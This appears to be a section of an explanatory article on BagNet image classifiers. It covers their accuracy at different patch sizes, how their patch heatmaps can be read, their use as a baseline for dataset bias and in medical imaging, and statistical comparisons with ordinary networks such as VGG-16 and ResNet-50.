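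BagNet-17 is only slightly slower than ResNet-50 when processing one image at a time. Xiang and colleagues measured 12.1 milliseconds per image for BagNet-17 and 11.8 for ResNet-50. This is probably because a single image doesn't keep a graphics processor fully busy, so processing the extra positions adds little time. Running a network separately on each piece of an image takes much longer. In the same test, a ResNet-50 that processed every 25-pixel-wide strip of the image by itself took 387.9 milliseconds.

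### Accuracy at each patch size

Brendel and Bethge report top-5 accuracy of 80.5% for BagNet-17 and 87.6% for BagNet-33. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report top-1 accuracy of 41.4% for BagNet-9, 55.1% for BagNet-17 and 61.3% for BagNet-33 in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The second column of each pair below is from BagNets v2, for which berenslab retrained all three networks.

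| Network | Patch as share of image area | Top-1, original | Top-1, retrained | Top-5, original | Top-5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | 41.4% | 46.1% | – | 70.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 87.6% | 86.3% |

The 61.3% top-1 accuracy that Doshi and colleagues report is probably too low for the original BagNet-33. berenslab found that the original weights include "dead" layers, whose weights are close to zero. These layers contribute nothing at full precision, but at lower precision they spread rounding errors through the network. The original BagNet-33 scores 66.7% at full precision, 64.2% in TF32 (a faster format with fewer digits, which newer hardware often uses by default) and 58.0% in mixed precision. The 61.3% figure lies between the last two, so reduced precision may explain it. The retrained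 BagNet-33 scores 65.5% in all three formats.

How close BagNets come to a standard network depends on the network and the measure. BagNet-17 is level with AlexNet, which gets about 80% top-5 and just under 57% top-1. BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy is 2.5 points below the 90.1% that Brendel and Bethge give for VGG-16. ResNet-50 is well ahead of both BagNets. The ResNet-50 weights in common use in 2019 reach 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5, so BagNet-33 at full precision is more than nine points behind on top-1 and about five behind on top-5. If the 61.3% figure is used for BagNet-33 instead, the top-1 gap is almost 15 points. BagNet-17 is about 20 points behind ResNet-50 on top-1.

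BagNet-33 makes 1.4 times as many top-1 errors as ResNet-50 and roughly 1.7 times as many top-5 errors, so it does relatively worse on top-5 even though the gap in accuracy is smaller. The error ratio is larger still on ImageNette, a subset of ten easily distinguished classes such as "church", "chain saw" and "golf ball", where Xiang and colleagues measured 99.6% for ResNet-50, 97.2% for BagNet-33, 95.9% for BagNet-17 and 92.5% for BagNet-9. BagNet-33 is 2.4 points behind ResNet-50 but makes seven times as many errors. Small patches are enough to classify most images, but even when the classes are easy to tell apart, a network that can combine information over longer distances gets some of the rest right.

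Even patches of 9 × 9 pixels, each less than a six-hundredth of the image's area, are enough to pick the right label out of 1,000 for more than 40% of images. The retrained BagNet-9 gets 70.4% top-5 accuracy, about four points below a Fisher vector system that used larger regions and some information about position. Xiang and colleagues also tested BagNet-17 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide images in ten classes, after enlarging each image to 192 pixels. At that size, a 17-pixel patch covers only about three of the original pixels in each direction, or slightly more counting the blur from the enlargement. BagNet-17 classified 85.4% of the images correctly, compared with 97.0% for ResNet-50.

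BagNet-17 also does about as well as the scattering network of Oyallon and colleagues. That network's local features are nearly the same width, but its last layers can use the features' spatial order and the interactions between them. BagNet learns its local features from the start, while the scattering transform is fixed, so better features may have compensated for ignoring how the patches are arranged. Even so, a network can reach AlexNet's level of accuracy without relating distant parts of an image to each other.

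In the retrained networks, widening the patches from 9 to 17 pixels adds 12 points of top-1 accuracy, and widening them from 17 to 33 adds 7. *Needles in Haystacks* cites BagNet as evidence that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the receptive field. Strictly logarithmic growth would give about the same gain for each doubling, but the second gain here is smaller, and three patch sizes are too few to establish a curve.

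The networks differ in more than patch size. A 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution between the same numbers of filters, so narrowing the windows also makes the network smaller. BagNet-33 has about 18 million weights and BagNet-9 just under 16 million, compared with about 25.6 million for ResNet-50. This reduction may explain some of the lost accuracy. *Needles in Haystacks* compensated by giving the narrowed layers 2.5 times as many filters, but Brendel and Bethge did not. However, BagNet's finer grid preserves detail that ResNet-50 averages away or skips, which may have helped BagNet's accuracy.

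BagNet's accuracy is best read as a lower bound on the accuracy possible with patches of a given size, as Brendel and Bethge propose. A better design or better training could raise accuracy with the same 33-pixel patches. The gap to ResNet-50 also doesn't establish which of range, order and interaction matters most, because BagNet lacks all three.

Since 2019, newer training recipes with better optimisation and stronger data augmentation have raised the top-1 accuracy of an unchanged ResNet-50 from 76.1% to about 80%. BagNets v2 does not show whether BagNet would gain as much, because berenslab trained for 90 epochs with essentially the original method, though with batches of 1,024 and only 95% of the training images. The retrained BagNet-33 is about a point less accurate than the original at full precision. No BagNet trained with a modern recipe appears to have been published. The 2019 BagNet-33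 is about 13 points less accurate in top-1 than a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, but that gap reflects several years of progress in training as well as the effect of small patches.

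## What single patches reveal about decisions and datasets

Since BagNet only averages its patch scores, they can serve as a heatmap of the decision. BagNet-33 produces a 24-by-24 heatmap for each of the 1,000 classes. Positive scores mark patches that raised the class's logit, and negative scores mark patches that lowered it.

### Reading a heatmap

The choice between two classes $a$ and $b$ comes down to the difference between their heatmaps:

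$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_{ia} - e_{ib})$$

In the four-patch photograph of a bicycle and a park bench, "bicycle" scored 3 and "unicycle" 1.5. The hub of the wheel put "bicycle" ahead by 4, the edge of the wheel by 2 and the grass by 1, while the bench seat put it behind by 1. The average of these four differences is the final lead of 1.5. The grass would look blank on the bicycle heatmap, where its score is 0, but it helped "bicycle" win by counting against "unicycle". Someone who looks only at the winner's heatmap can miss such evidence.

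BagNet's decision depends only on the patch scores shown in its heatmaps, so the heatmaps account for it exactly. For ordinary networks, researchers usually compute a saliency map afterwards, for instance by covering parts of the image or measuring how the score responds to very small changes. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) cites several studies in which such maps failed to reflect how the network reached its answer. One reason accurate maps are difficult to produce is that parts of an image can interact. If a network requires both a wheel and a frame, no pair of numbers for the two parts can match the effect of covering each one alone and also add up to the effect of covering both. In BagNet, the effects of distant parts always add up, so this problem doesn't arise.

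BagNet's small receptive field ties each score to one small square of the image, which a linear final step alone cannot do. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, made the per-position scores of a trained ResNet-50 the sole input to its decision, with no loss of accuracy. Like BagNet's, the resulting map adds up exactly to the logit, but it is coarse, and each position can draw on most of the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that this makes it unclear how the map relates to the pixels.

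The heatmap shows less about what happens inside each patch. Away from the image's edges, most pixels lie in 16 of BagNet-33's overlapping patches, so a bright spot on the map can't be traced to a single detail. A high score for a patch of spokes could come from the crossing lines, the shine of the metal or both. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, note that the map from their patch-based model of chest X-rays likewise locates the evidence, but that the network that scores each patch remains a black box. Pawlowski and Glocker (2019), in *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?*, built three-dimensional BagNets for brain scans and found the local maps hard to interpret. In the maps for age, a few very high values dominated the average, and the maps didn't show why.

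### The patches with the most evidence

Brendel and Bethge first looked at heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images. Most of the evidence lay around the outlines of objects or on distinctive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin. For animals, the eyes and legs mattered. The forest behind a deer contributed very little.

They then searched the whole validation set for the patches with the highest score for a given class. They made one selection from images with that label and another from images with a different label, where a high score can cause an error. Some of the results were what one would expect, and others say more about the photographs than about the class:

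| Class | What the top patches show | Where the same evidence misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tench (a large fish) | Fingers in front of a greenish background | – |
| Book jacket | Text on the cover | Text on T-shirts and websites |
| Groom | The edge between suit and neck | Many other classes with people in suits |
| Flamingo | The beak | Other birds, such as storks |
| Handheld computer | – | The keys of a typewriter |

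Fingers appear in these patches because people photograph a tench by holding it up like a trophy. They are good evidence on ImageNet, where the test and training photographs come from the same kinds of source, but they would not help identify a tench under water. These patches are the most extreme of many thousands, so they show the strongest evidence BagNet uses. A typical tench photograph may get its score from patches with weaker evidence.

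Heatmaps can also help explain errors. One photograph with the label "cleaver" has pieces of green cucumber at the top, and BagNet-33 called it "granny smith", a green apple. The three patches with the most evidence for "granny smith" show the curved green edges of the cucumber pieces, which look like the edge of an apple when seen alone. A wider view would include the flat cut faces and the cutting scene around them, but BagNet can't use one part of the picture to reinterpret another. In similar cases, the lettering in a picture of a miniskirt led to "book jacket", and a green blanket with a lumpy texture led to "guacamole". Brendel and Bethge selected these images because VGG-16 also got them wrong, so these examples don't show how often the two networks make the same mistakes.

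### Yes-or-no votes

To test how much the exact size of each patch score matters, Brendel and Bethge replaced every score in BagNet-33's heatmaps with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was not. A class's logit then becomes the share of patches that score above the threshold for that class. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original 87.6%.

With a threshold of 3, the photograph of the bicycle and the bench has two votes for "bicycle", one for "park bench" and one for "unicycle". The prediction stays the same, although the wheel's hub, which scores 12, now counts no more than its edge, which scores 4. The result suggests that BagNet seldom depends on one patch with a very high score, and that it recognises most images by adding up some evidence from each of many patches, which is close to counting visual words.

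The votes are not independent, because neighbouring BagNet-33 patches share about three quarters of their pixels. A single hand holding a tench may therefore produce a cluster of votes. Top-5 accuracy is also a lenient measure, and the loss is small only for well-chosen thresholds.

The result seems at odds with Xiang and colleagues' finding that BagNet did badly when they trained it to average probabilities or single predictions. But Brendel and Bethge changed the scores after training, and in their version a patch can vote for several classes at once. A patch's probabilities must sum to 1, so a patch of brown fur that suits 50 breeds of dog can give each breed only about 2%, whereas it can cast a full vote for all 50. That may be why Xiang and colleagues' change did much more harm.

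### Patch models as a baseline for datasets

If a model that sees only small patches does well on a dataset, high accuracy on that dataset can't show that another model uses whole objects. Brendel and Bethge propose using BagNets to check new tasks for this. A low BagNet score doesn't prove that a task needs larger structures, because another model might score higher using patches of the same size.

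Pawlowski and Glocker applied the idea to brain scans of 652 healthy adults. A network limited to cubes 9 mm wide identified a person's sex correctly in 83.2% of cases, compared with 80.9% for one with a 177 mm receptive field. With 131 people in the test set, the difference is about three people. For age, the average error fell steadily from 5.53 years with the smallest cubes to 3.86 with the largest receptive field. Larger receptive fields therefore improved age predictions but had no visible benefit for sex, although the largest network may have overfitted.

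A classifier can sometimes predict an image's label from parts of the image that don't show the object. PlantVillage contains about 54,000 photographs of single leaves on plain backgrounds, in 38 classes of healthy and diseased crops. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a simple classifier on eight pixels per image, from the corners and the middles of the sides. It reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The same method got 11.7% on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. The eight pixels contain nothing about disease, so they must reflect how the pictures were taken, such as the light on the day. Removing the background doesn't solve the problem, as Noyan found that a single number for the blurriness of the leaf alone still gave 10.0%.

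Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, fine-tuned four ordinary convolutional networks on whole images from eight plant datasets, seven of them agricultural. They then cut five 20-by-20-pixel squares from each test image, one from each corner and one from the centre, enlarged each square to full size and had the networks classify it without retraining. The corners usually show soil, sky or other background, though some contain part of the plant. The figures below are averages over the four networks and, for patches, also over the five positions.

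| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | Whole images | 20-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% |

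The "guessing" column wrongly assumes that all classes are equally common, which can make the networks seem hardly to need the plants in WeedCrop and DeepWeeds. *DeepWeeds* (2018), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports 17,509 images, of which just over 8,000 show one of eight weeds. The rest form a single "negative" class, so a network that always answers "negative" would score about 50%. When Dalal and colleagues tested equal numbers of images from every class, patch accuracy on DeepWeeds dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

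The imbalance in WeedCrop is larger still, and one can work it out from another of their figures. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it names the class) and recall (how many of the class's images it finds). Someone who guesses at random between two classes has a recall of one half for each, and a precision equal to the share of images in that class. If the larger class has share $p$, the average F1 is

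$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{p+\frac12}+\frac{1-p}{\frac32-p}\right)$$

Dalal and colleagues report 38.7% for random guesses on WeedCrop, which implies that $p$ is about 93%. Always naming the larger class would therefore do as well as the networks did with either patches or whole images. In the balanced test, two of the four networks scored almost exactly 50% on WeedCrop patches, as they would by giving every patch the same answer. The other two scored above chance.

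OpenSprayer gave the strongest result on the balanced test, with all four networks scoring above chance. On Cassava, only one network stayed clearly above chance. Sugarcane and PlantVillage were not included in the test. Some datasets therefore do provide evidence that these networks can classify from background, but it is much weaker than the raw accuracies suggest. Patch accuracy should also be compared with the score for always naming the most common class.

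The two PlantVillage results also differ because the tests measure different things. Noyan trained on the fragments, which measures how much information about the labels they contain. Dalal and colleagues trained on whole leaves and tested on blurry enlargements unlike anything in the training set, which measures how well that particular network can classify them. Their 12.9% therefore doesn't mean that PlantVillage's backgrounds are harmless. BagNet is closer to Noyan's test because it learns from small patches, but it also averages over hundreds of them per image.

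### Medical images

Brendel and Bethge expected BagNets to be useful in medicine, where a doctor may want to check the evidence and might accept slightly lower accuracy to do so. The closest application so far is detecting early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease whose first signs are tiny bulges and bleeds in the retina. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches on 512-pixel retinal photographs. They penalized large patch scores, which pushes most of the heatmap towards zero and leaves a few suspicious spots. On ten outside datasets, this sparse BagNet was more accurate than ResNet-50 on five and less accurate on five. About 94% of the regions it highlighted contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for a saliency method applied to ResNet-50.

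Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the study, then graded deliberately difficult images. They were right 61.1% of the time alone, 75.8% when they saw the model's prediction, and 78.6% when they also saw boxes around the patches with the most evidence. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes mainly reduced the average decision time, from 15.9 seconds with the prediction alone to 11.7.

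Proto-BagNet is meant to show what a patch contains as well as where it is. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues designed it in *This actually looks like that* (2024) to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. It compares each patch with ten learned examples, five per class, which are real patches from training images. An ophthalmologist who saw the five disease examples without context could describe each one, for instance as "soft drusen". When the researchers covered everything except the patches the model had matched most closely, its performance barely changed. The examples don't fully explain the model's decisions, because two patches can be similar to a network for reasons a person wouldn't recognise. Brendel and Bethge had raised this objection against an earlier model of this type.

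Larger lesions are harder for BagNet. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) found that BagNet matched ResNet-50 at grading diabetic retinopathy but fell behind on age-related macular degeneration, where lesions tend to be larger. Adding self-attention after the BagNet features raised its accuracy on macular degeneration from 74.5% to 76.8%, but it also let each position on the final map draw on its neighbours, so the map no longer ties each score to one 33-pixel square. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) also combines local and global features, using BagNet-33 as the local branch.

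MedicalPatchNet keeps the strict separation but uses larger patches. It cuts a 512-pixel chest X-ray into 64 squares that don't overlap, scores each with the same network and averages the logits. The table compares these models with ordinary networks. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it.

| Task | Local model | Ordinary network |
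|---|---|---|
| Drusen, accuracy | Proto-BagNet 96.8%, plain BagNet 98.8% | ResNet-50 99.4% |
| Early diabetic retinopathy, accuracy | Sparse BagNet 90.6% | ResNet-50 91.4% |
| Early diabetic retinopathy, AUROC | Sparse BagNet 0.904 | ResNet-50 0.935 |
| Diabetic retinopathy grade, accuracy | BagNet 85.9% | ResNet-50 85.7% |
| Macular degeneration grade, accuracy | BagNet 74.5% | ResNet-50 78.2% |
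| 14 chest X-ray labels, mean AUROC | MedicalPatchNet 0.902 | EfficientNetV2-S 0.911 |

In one X-ray that MedicalPatchNet wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the map traced a chest tube. Doctors use such tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the model had learned a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why an accurate map may look bad in such cases. If every X-ray with a fracture carried the letter R, a network could rely on the letter alone. An accurate map would then highlight only the letter, and would score worse at locating fractures than a map that highlighted bones at random.

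Pneumonia was the main exception to MedicalPatchNet's near-parity, and larger patches did noticeably better on it. Wienholt and colleagues also expect difficulty with pulmonary congestion, which often appears as an enlarged heart with changes in both lungs. A model that averages patch scores can add up the evidence from these signs, but it can't make its prediction depend on whether they occur together.

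## Do ordinary networks decide the way BagNet does?

BagNet only adds up evidence from small patches, while ordinary networks can combine distant parts of an image. To find out how much they do so, Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 (the numbers are layer counts). They looked at class scores, accuracy on scrambled images, the effect of covering several parts of an image at once, the image regions that matter most, and accuracy for each class. They concluded that deep networks' lead over older bag-of-features methods comes mostly from "better fine-tuning" and not from a different way of deciding. Their evidence is fairly good for VGG-16 and much weaker for the deeper networks.

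### Correlated class scores

The simplest way to compare two networks is to correlate the logits they give to the same images. The Pearson correlation is 1 if one network's logits are a rising linear function of the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The correlation with VGG-16's logits was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. A linear rescaling of BagNet-33's logits would therefore account for about 77% (0.88 squared) of the variation in VGG-16's.

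It's hard to say how impressive this is without knowing what two accurate but unrelated networks would score. Any accurate network that sees a beagle gives high scores to beagles and similar hounds, lower ones to other dogs, and very low ones to fire engines. Suppose each network's logits have a common part of this kind, with variance $C$, and a private part that is unrelated to the other network's, with variance $P$. Their correlation is then

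$$r = \frac{C}{C+P}$$

With $C = 3$ and $P = 1$, the correlation is 0.75, even if one network relies on fur and the other on the dog's outline. Brendel and Bethge don't report the correlation between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, or between two copies of VGG-16 trained from different starting weights, either of which would be the natural baseline.

Mania, Miller and colleagues provide a rough substitute in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). They measured how often each pair among 66 ImageNet models was both right or both wrong. The average was 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their errors independently. Ordinary networks therefore resemble one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and some of BagNet's resemblance to VGG-16 probably has the same causes.

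The correlation also rises with BagNet's accuracy, so part of the increase from 0.70 to 0.88 may come from BagNet-33 being right more often than BagNet-9. Brendel and Bethge treat these figures as a first hint, because the correlations don't show how either network computed its scores.

### Texturised photographs

Rearranging BagNet's features leaves its decision unchanged. Brendel and Bethge tested whether the same is true of VGG-16 by scrambling photographs with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. This method preserves the Gram matrices of a network's features but discards most information about their locations. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original photographs to 79.4% on the scrambled images.

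Scrambling the images doubled VGG-16's errors, from about 10% to about 21% of images, so it removed some useful information. But VGG-16 still recognised about four in five scrambled images, many of which Brendel and Bethge consider difficult for people. They give examples but don't report human accuracy.

This is good evidence that VGG-16 makes little use of the order of its final features, but less direct evidence about how large an area each feature responds to. A late VGG-16 feature can cover up to 212 pixels. If many such features responded to two wheels with a frame between them, a synthetic image that matched their statistics would tend to contain that arrangement somewhere. The synthetic images look scattered, which suggests that few features work this way.

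However, the method favors VGG-16. The program adjusts the pixels until they reproduce the statistics of VGG features, so the images may contain details that help VGG-16 but that another network would ignore. Showing the same images to a ResNet would be one way to check, but Brendel and Bethge report no such result.

Brendel and Bethge also could not repeat the whole procedure with the other networks, because texture synthesis is known to fail with the features of ResNets and DenseNets. Nobody fully understood why in 2019. They suggest that stronger interactions between image parts may be the reason, which would make the failure a sign that these networks differ from BagNet. The 79.4% therefore applies to one family of networks, which was no longer the most accurate by 2019. Later tests that shuffle tiles of an image don't have this limitation.

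### Covering parts separately and together

Whether distant parts interact is easier to test on any network. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of a class for image $x$, and let $\delta_i$ be the change to the pixels that covers part $i$. If the parts don't interact, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \Big(\ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta_i)\Big)$$

The left side is the drop in the logit when all the parts are covered at once, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each part is covered alone. For BagNet-$q$, the two sides are equal whenever the parts are more than $q$ pixels apart.

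Suppose an additive network gives a photograph a bicycle logit of 10. Covering the front wheel might lower the logit by 3, covering the back wheel by 3, and covering the saddle by 1. Covering all three parts would then lower it by exactly the sum of those drops, 7, leaving a logit of 3.

In a network for which one wheel is almost as good as two, covering either wheel alone lowers the logit only from 10 to 9.5, and covering the saddle lowers it to 9. These separate drops add up to 2. But if covering all three parts still lowers the logit to 3, the joint drop is 7, and the equation fails by 5. In a network that relies on seeing both wheels together, the separate drops would instead add up to more than the joint drop.

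Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. This covers about a quarter of the image and leaves gaps one square wide between the covered squares. With 28-pixel squares, a 224-pixel image has 64 squares, and 16 are covered. Brendel and Bethge measured the effect of covering the squares one at a time and all together, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation. They then repeated this for other square sizes.

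Correlation is a lenient way to test an equation, because two quantities can be perfectly correlated without being equal. The invented numbers below are for three photographs and three networks:

| Photograph | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop, additive network | Joint drop, network that always loses half the sum | Joint drop, network with varying interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
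| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Correlation with the sum | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network in the fourth column violates the equation for every photograph but still gets a perfect correlation. The measure detects interactions only if their size varies between images in a way that the separate drops don't predict. A high correlation therefore means one can predict the joint effect from the separate effects, which is slightly weaker than saying the parts don't interact.

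The strongest result in favour of Brendel and Bethge's conclusion is that they found few interactions in VGG-16 between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16's architecture doesn't impose this limit, so training on ImageNet evidently did little to reward combining parts over longer distances.

Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks. An additive model with 33-pixel patches therefore approximates VGG-16 reasonably well, but ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 less well.

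The 30-pixel figure doesn't reflect distance alone, because the number and size of the squares change along with the gaps between them. In a 224-pixel image, squares 8 pixels wide cover 196 small areas, while squares 56 pixels wide cover four large ones. Some of the effect of square size may come from the covering itself.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that covering parts of an image can mislead a network regardless of what those parts showed. When they blacked out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions often changed even when they covered the least relevant parts first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the changed predictions had little to do with the original content.

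Brendel and Bethge also covered about a quarter of each image. Squares filled with average colours are less conspicuous than black ones, but Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other ways of filling them. Covering one square changes the image only slightly, while covering 16 in a regular grid creates a pattern that a network may respond to. The equation would then fail whether or not the network relates a wheel to a frame. This could have exaggerated the interactions in ResNets and DenseNets.

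Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares covered, which made its predictions much more stable. They also tested a vision transformer, which can leave out the covered patches instead of filling them with a colour. Repeating the additivity test on networks like these would better estimate how much distant parts interact.

### Covering the squares that matter most to BagNet

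BagNet's heatmaps can also help determine whether other networks rely on the same parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge used the heatmaps to find the 100 most important 8-by-8-pixel squares in each image. They covered these squares, about 13% of the image, and measured the probability another network still gave to the class it had ranked first. A low probability means that the network needed regions they had covered.

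For comparison, they used four methods that compute a heatmap using full access to the tested network's workings. DeepLIFT, which traces a score back through the layers to the pixels, was the best of the four for every network.

| Tested network | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.2% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
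| ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 42.3% | 33.9% | 32.6% | 35.9% |

The patches that BagNet uses as evidence clearly matter to ordinary networks too. BagNet-17's heatmaps did better than DeepLIFT's for all four networks, although BagNet-17 had no access to any of them. For ResNet-50, covering the squares that BagNet-17's heatmaps highlighted reduced the probability of the leading class to 26.3%, compared with 37.9% for DeepLIFT and 54.5% for the weakest of the four methods.

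The masking problem found by Jain and colleagues is unlikely to explain this result. In their test on ResNet-50, covering the squares selected by an explanation method changed predictions about as often as covering random squares. In Brendel and Bethge's test, the choice of squares made a large difference, even though every method covered the same number. The arrangement of the covered squares may still have had some effect, since the squares from one heatmap might be clustered and those from another scattered.

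But two networks can rely on the same regions and combine them differently. Covering a cat's eyes hurts both a network that recognises the cat by the arrangement of its eyes and nose and a network that counts eyes. A heatmap's result in this comparison also depends on how precisely it locates the evidence, not only on how similar its BagNet is to the tested network. BagNet-33 has the highest logit correlation with VGG-16, yet its heatmaps were the least effective of the three BagNets' on that network, probably because larger patches locate the evidence less exactly.

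The rows of the table differ more than the columns. With the same BagNet-17 squares covered, VGG-16 keeps 15.1% of the probability on its leading class and ResNet-152 keeps 37.1%. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. That is plausible, but a deeper network might also have more local evidence than it needs, or might have been more confident to begin with. If only two classes compete, a network with a lead of 6 logits gives its leading class a probability of 99.8%, and one with a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Losing the same 3 logits of evidence leaves the first network at 95% and the second at 50%.

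### Errors by class and by image

Brendel and Bethge also plotted BagNet-33's top-5 accuracy for each class against that of ordinary networks, and VGG-11's against VGG-16's for comparison. They called the distribution of errors across classes "fairly consistent" but gave no summary statistic.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the networks share a strategy. Nearly identical dog breeds are hard to tell apart by any method, and a class with many wrong labels lowers every network's score. Class accuracies also don't show which images a network gets wrong. The validation set has 50 images per class, so two networks that each get 40 right could make their ten errors on the same images or on ten different ones.

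Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a stricter measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of images, $c_{\text{obs}}$, on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. For classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and independent errors, chance alone would give

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible:

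$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the example, both accuracies for the class are 0.8 however the errors overlap, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is always 0.68. If the networks err on the same ten images, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 1. If they share two errors, the number expected by chance, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.68 and $\kappa$ is 0. If they share none, $\kappa$ is −0.25.

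The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues covered 16 standard convolutional networks and one recurrent network, but no BagNets. The standard networks were very consistent with one another. The highest consistency, 0.79, was between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with people. BagNets were not among the 52, but BagNet-9 did appear in a side experiment. The researchers suspected that flexible networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the labels without defining the object. If so, ResNet-50 should agree more with another flexible network than with one restricted to tiny patches. They tested this on five sets of altered images and found the following values of $\kappa$:

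| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

ResNet-50 agreed less with BagNet-9 than with the vision transformer on all five sets. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that ordinary networks decide like BagNets, because the bottom row shows that agreement can be just as low between two networks with the same architecture and different training images. The measure itself also has a problem.

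Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that $\kappa$ can't be high when two classifiers differ a lot in accuracy. The best case is that the stronger classifier gets everything right that the weaker one does. Writing $p$ for the lower accuracy and $P$ for the higher, this gives a maximum of

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2p(1-P)}{p + P - 2pP}$$

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, BagNet-9 has a top-1 accuracy of 41.4% and ResNet-50 has 76.1%. Because of this gap, their error consistency can't exceed 0.36. BagNet-33 at full precision has an accuracy of 66.7%, so its maximum error consistency with ResNet-50 is 0.77.

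The limit can be even lower on altered images. ResNet-50 recognised 54% of the silhouettes in the 2020 study. If BagNet-9 recognised only 10%, the limit would be 0.17, and the observed 0.14 would be nearly as much agreement as possible. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how few of these images BagNet-9 can recognise.

The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ is about 0.2 wide, and they recommend at least 1,000 images. The edge-drawing and silhouette sets have only 160 images each. The difference between 0.41 and 0.32 on edge drawings could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0.68 and 0.14 on silhouettes is too large to be.

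The results differ on the last and largest set, which has 1,280 images. Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and an answer counts as correct only if it names the shape. Here BagNet-9 agrees with ResNet-50 almost as much as the vision transformer does. In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that even BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn a rule close to ResNet-50's for such images, but they allow that their hypothesis about shortcuts may be wrong. They propose testing increasingly restricted versions of one network, and BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9 would make a good start.

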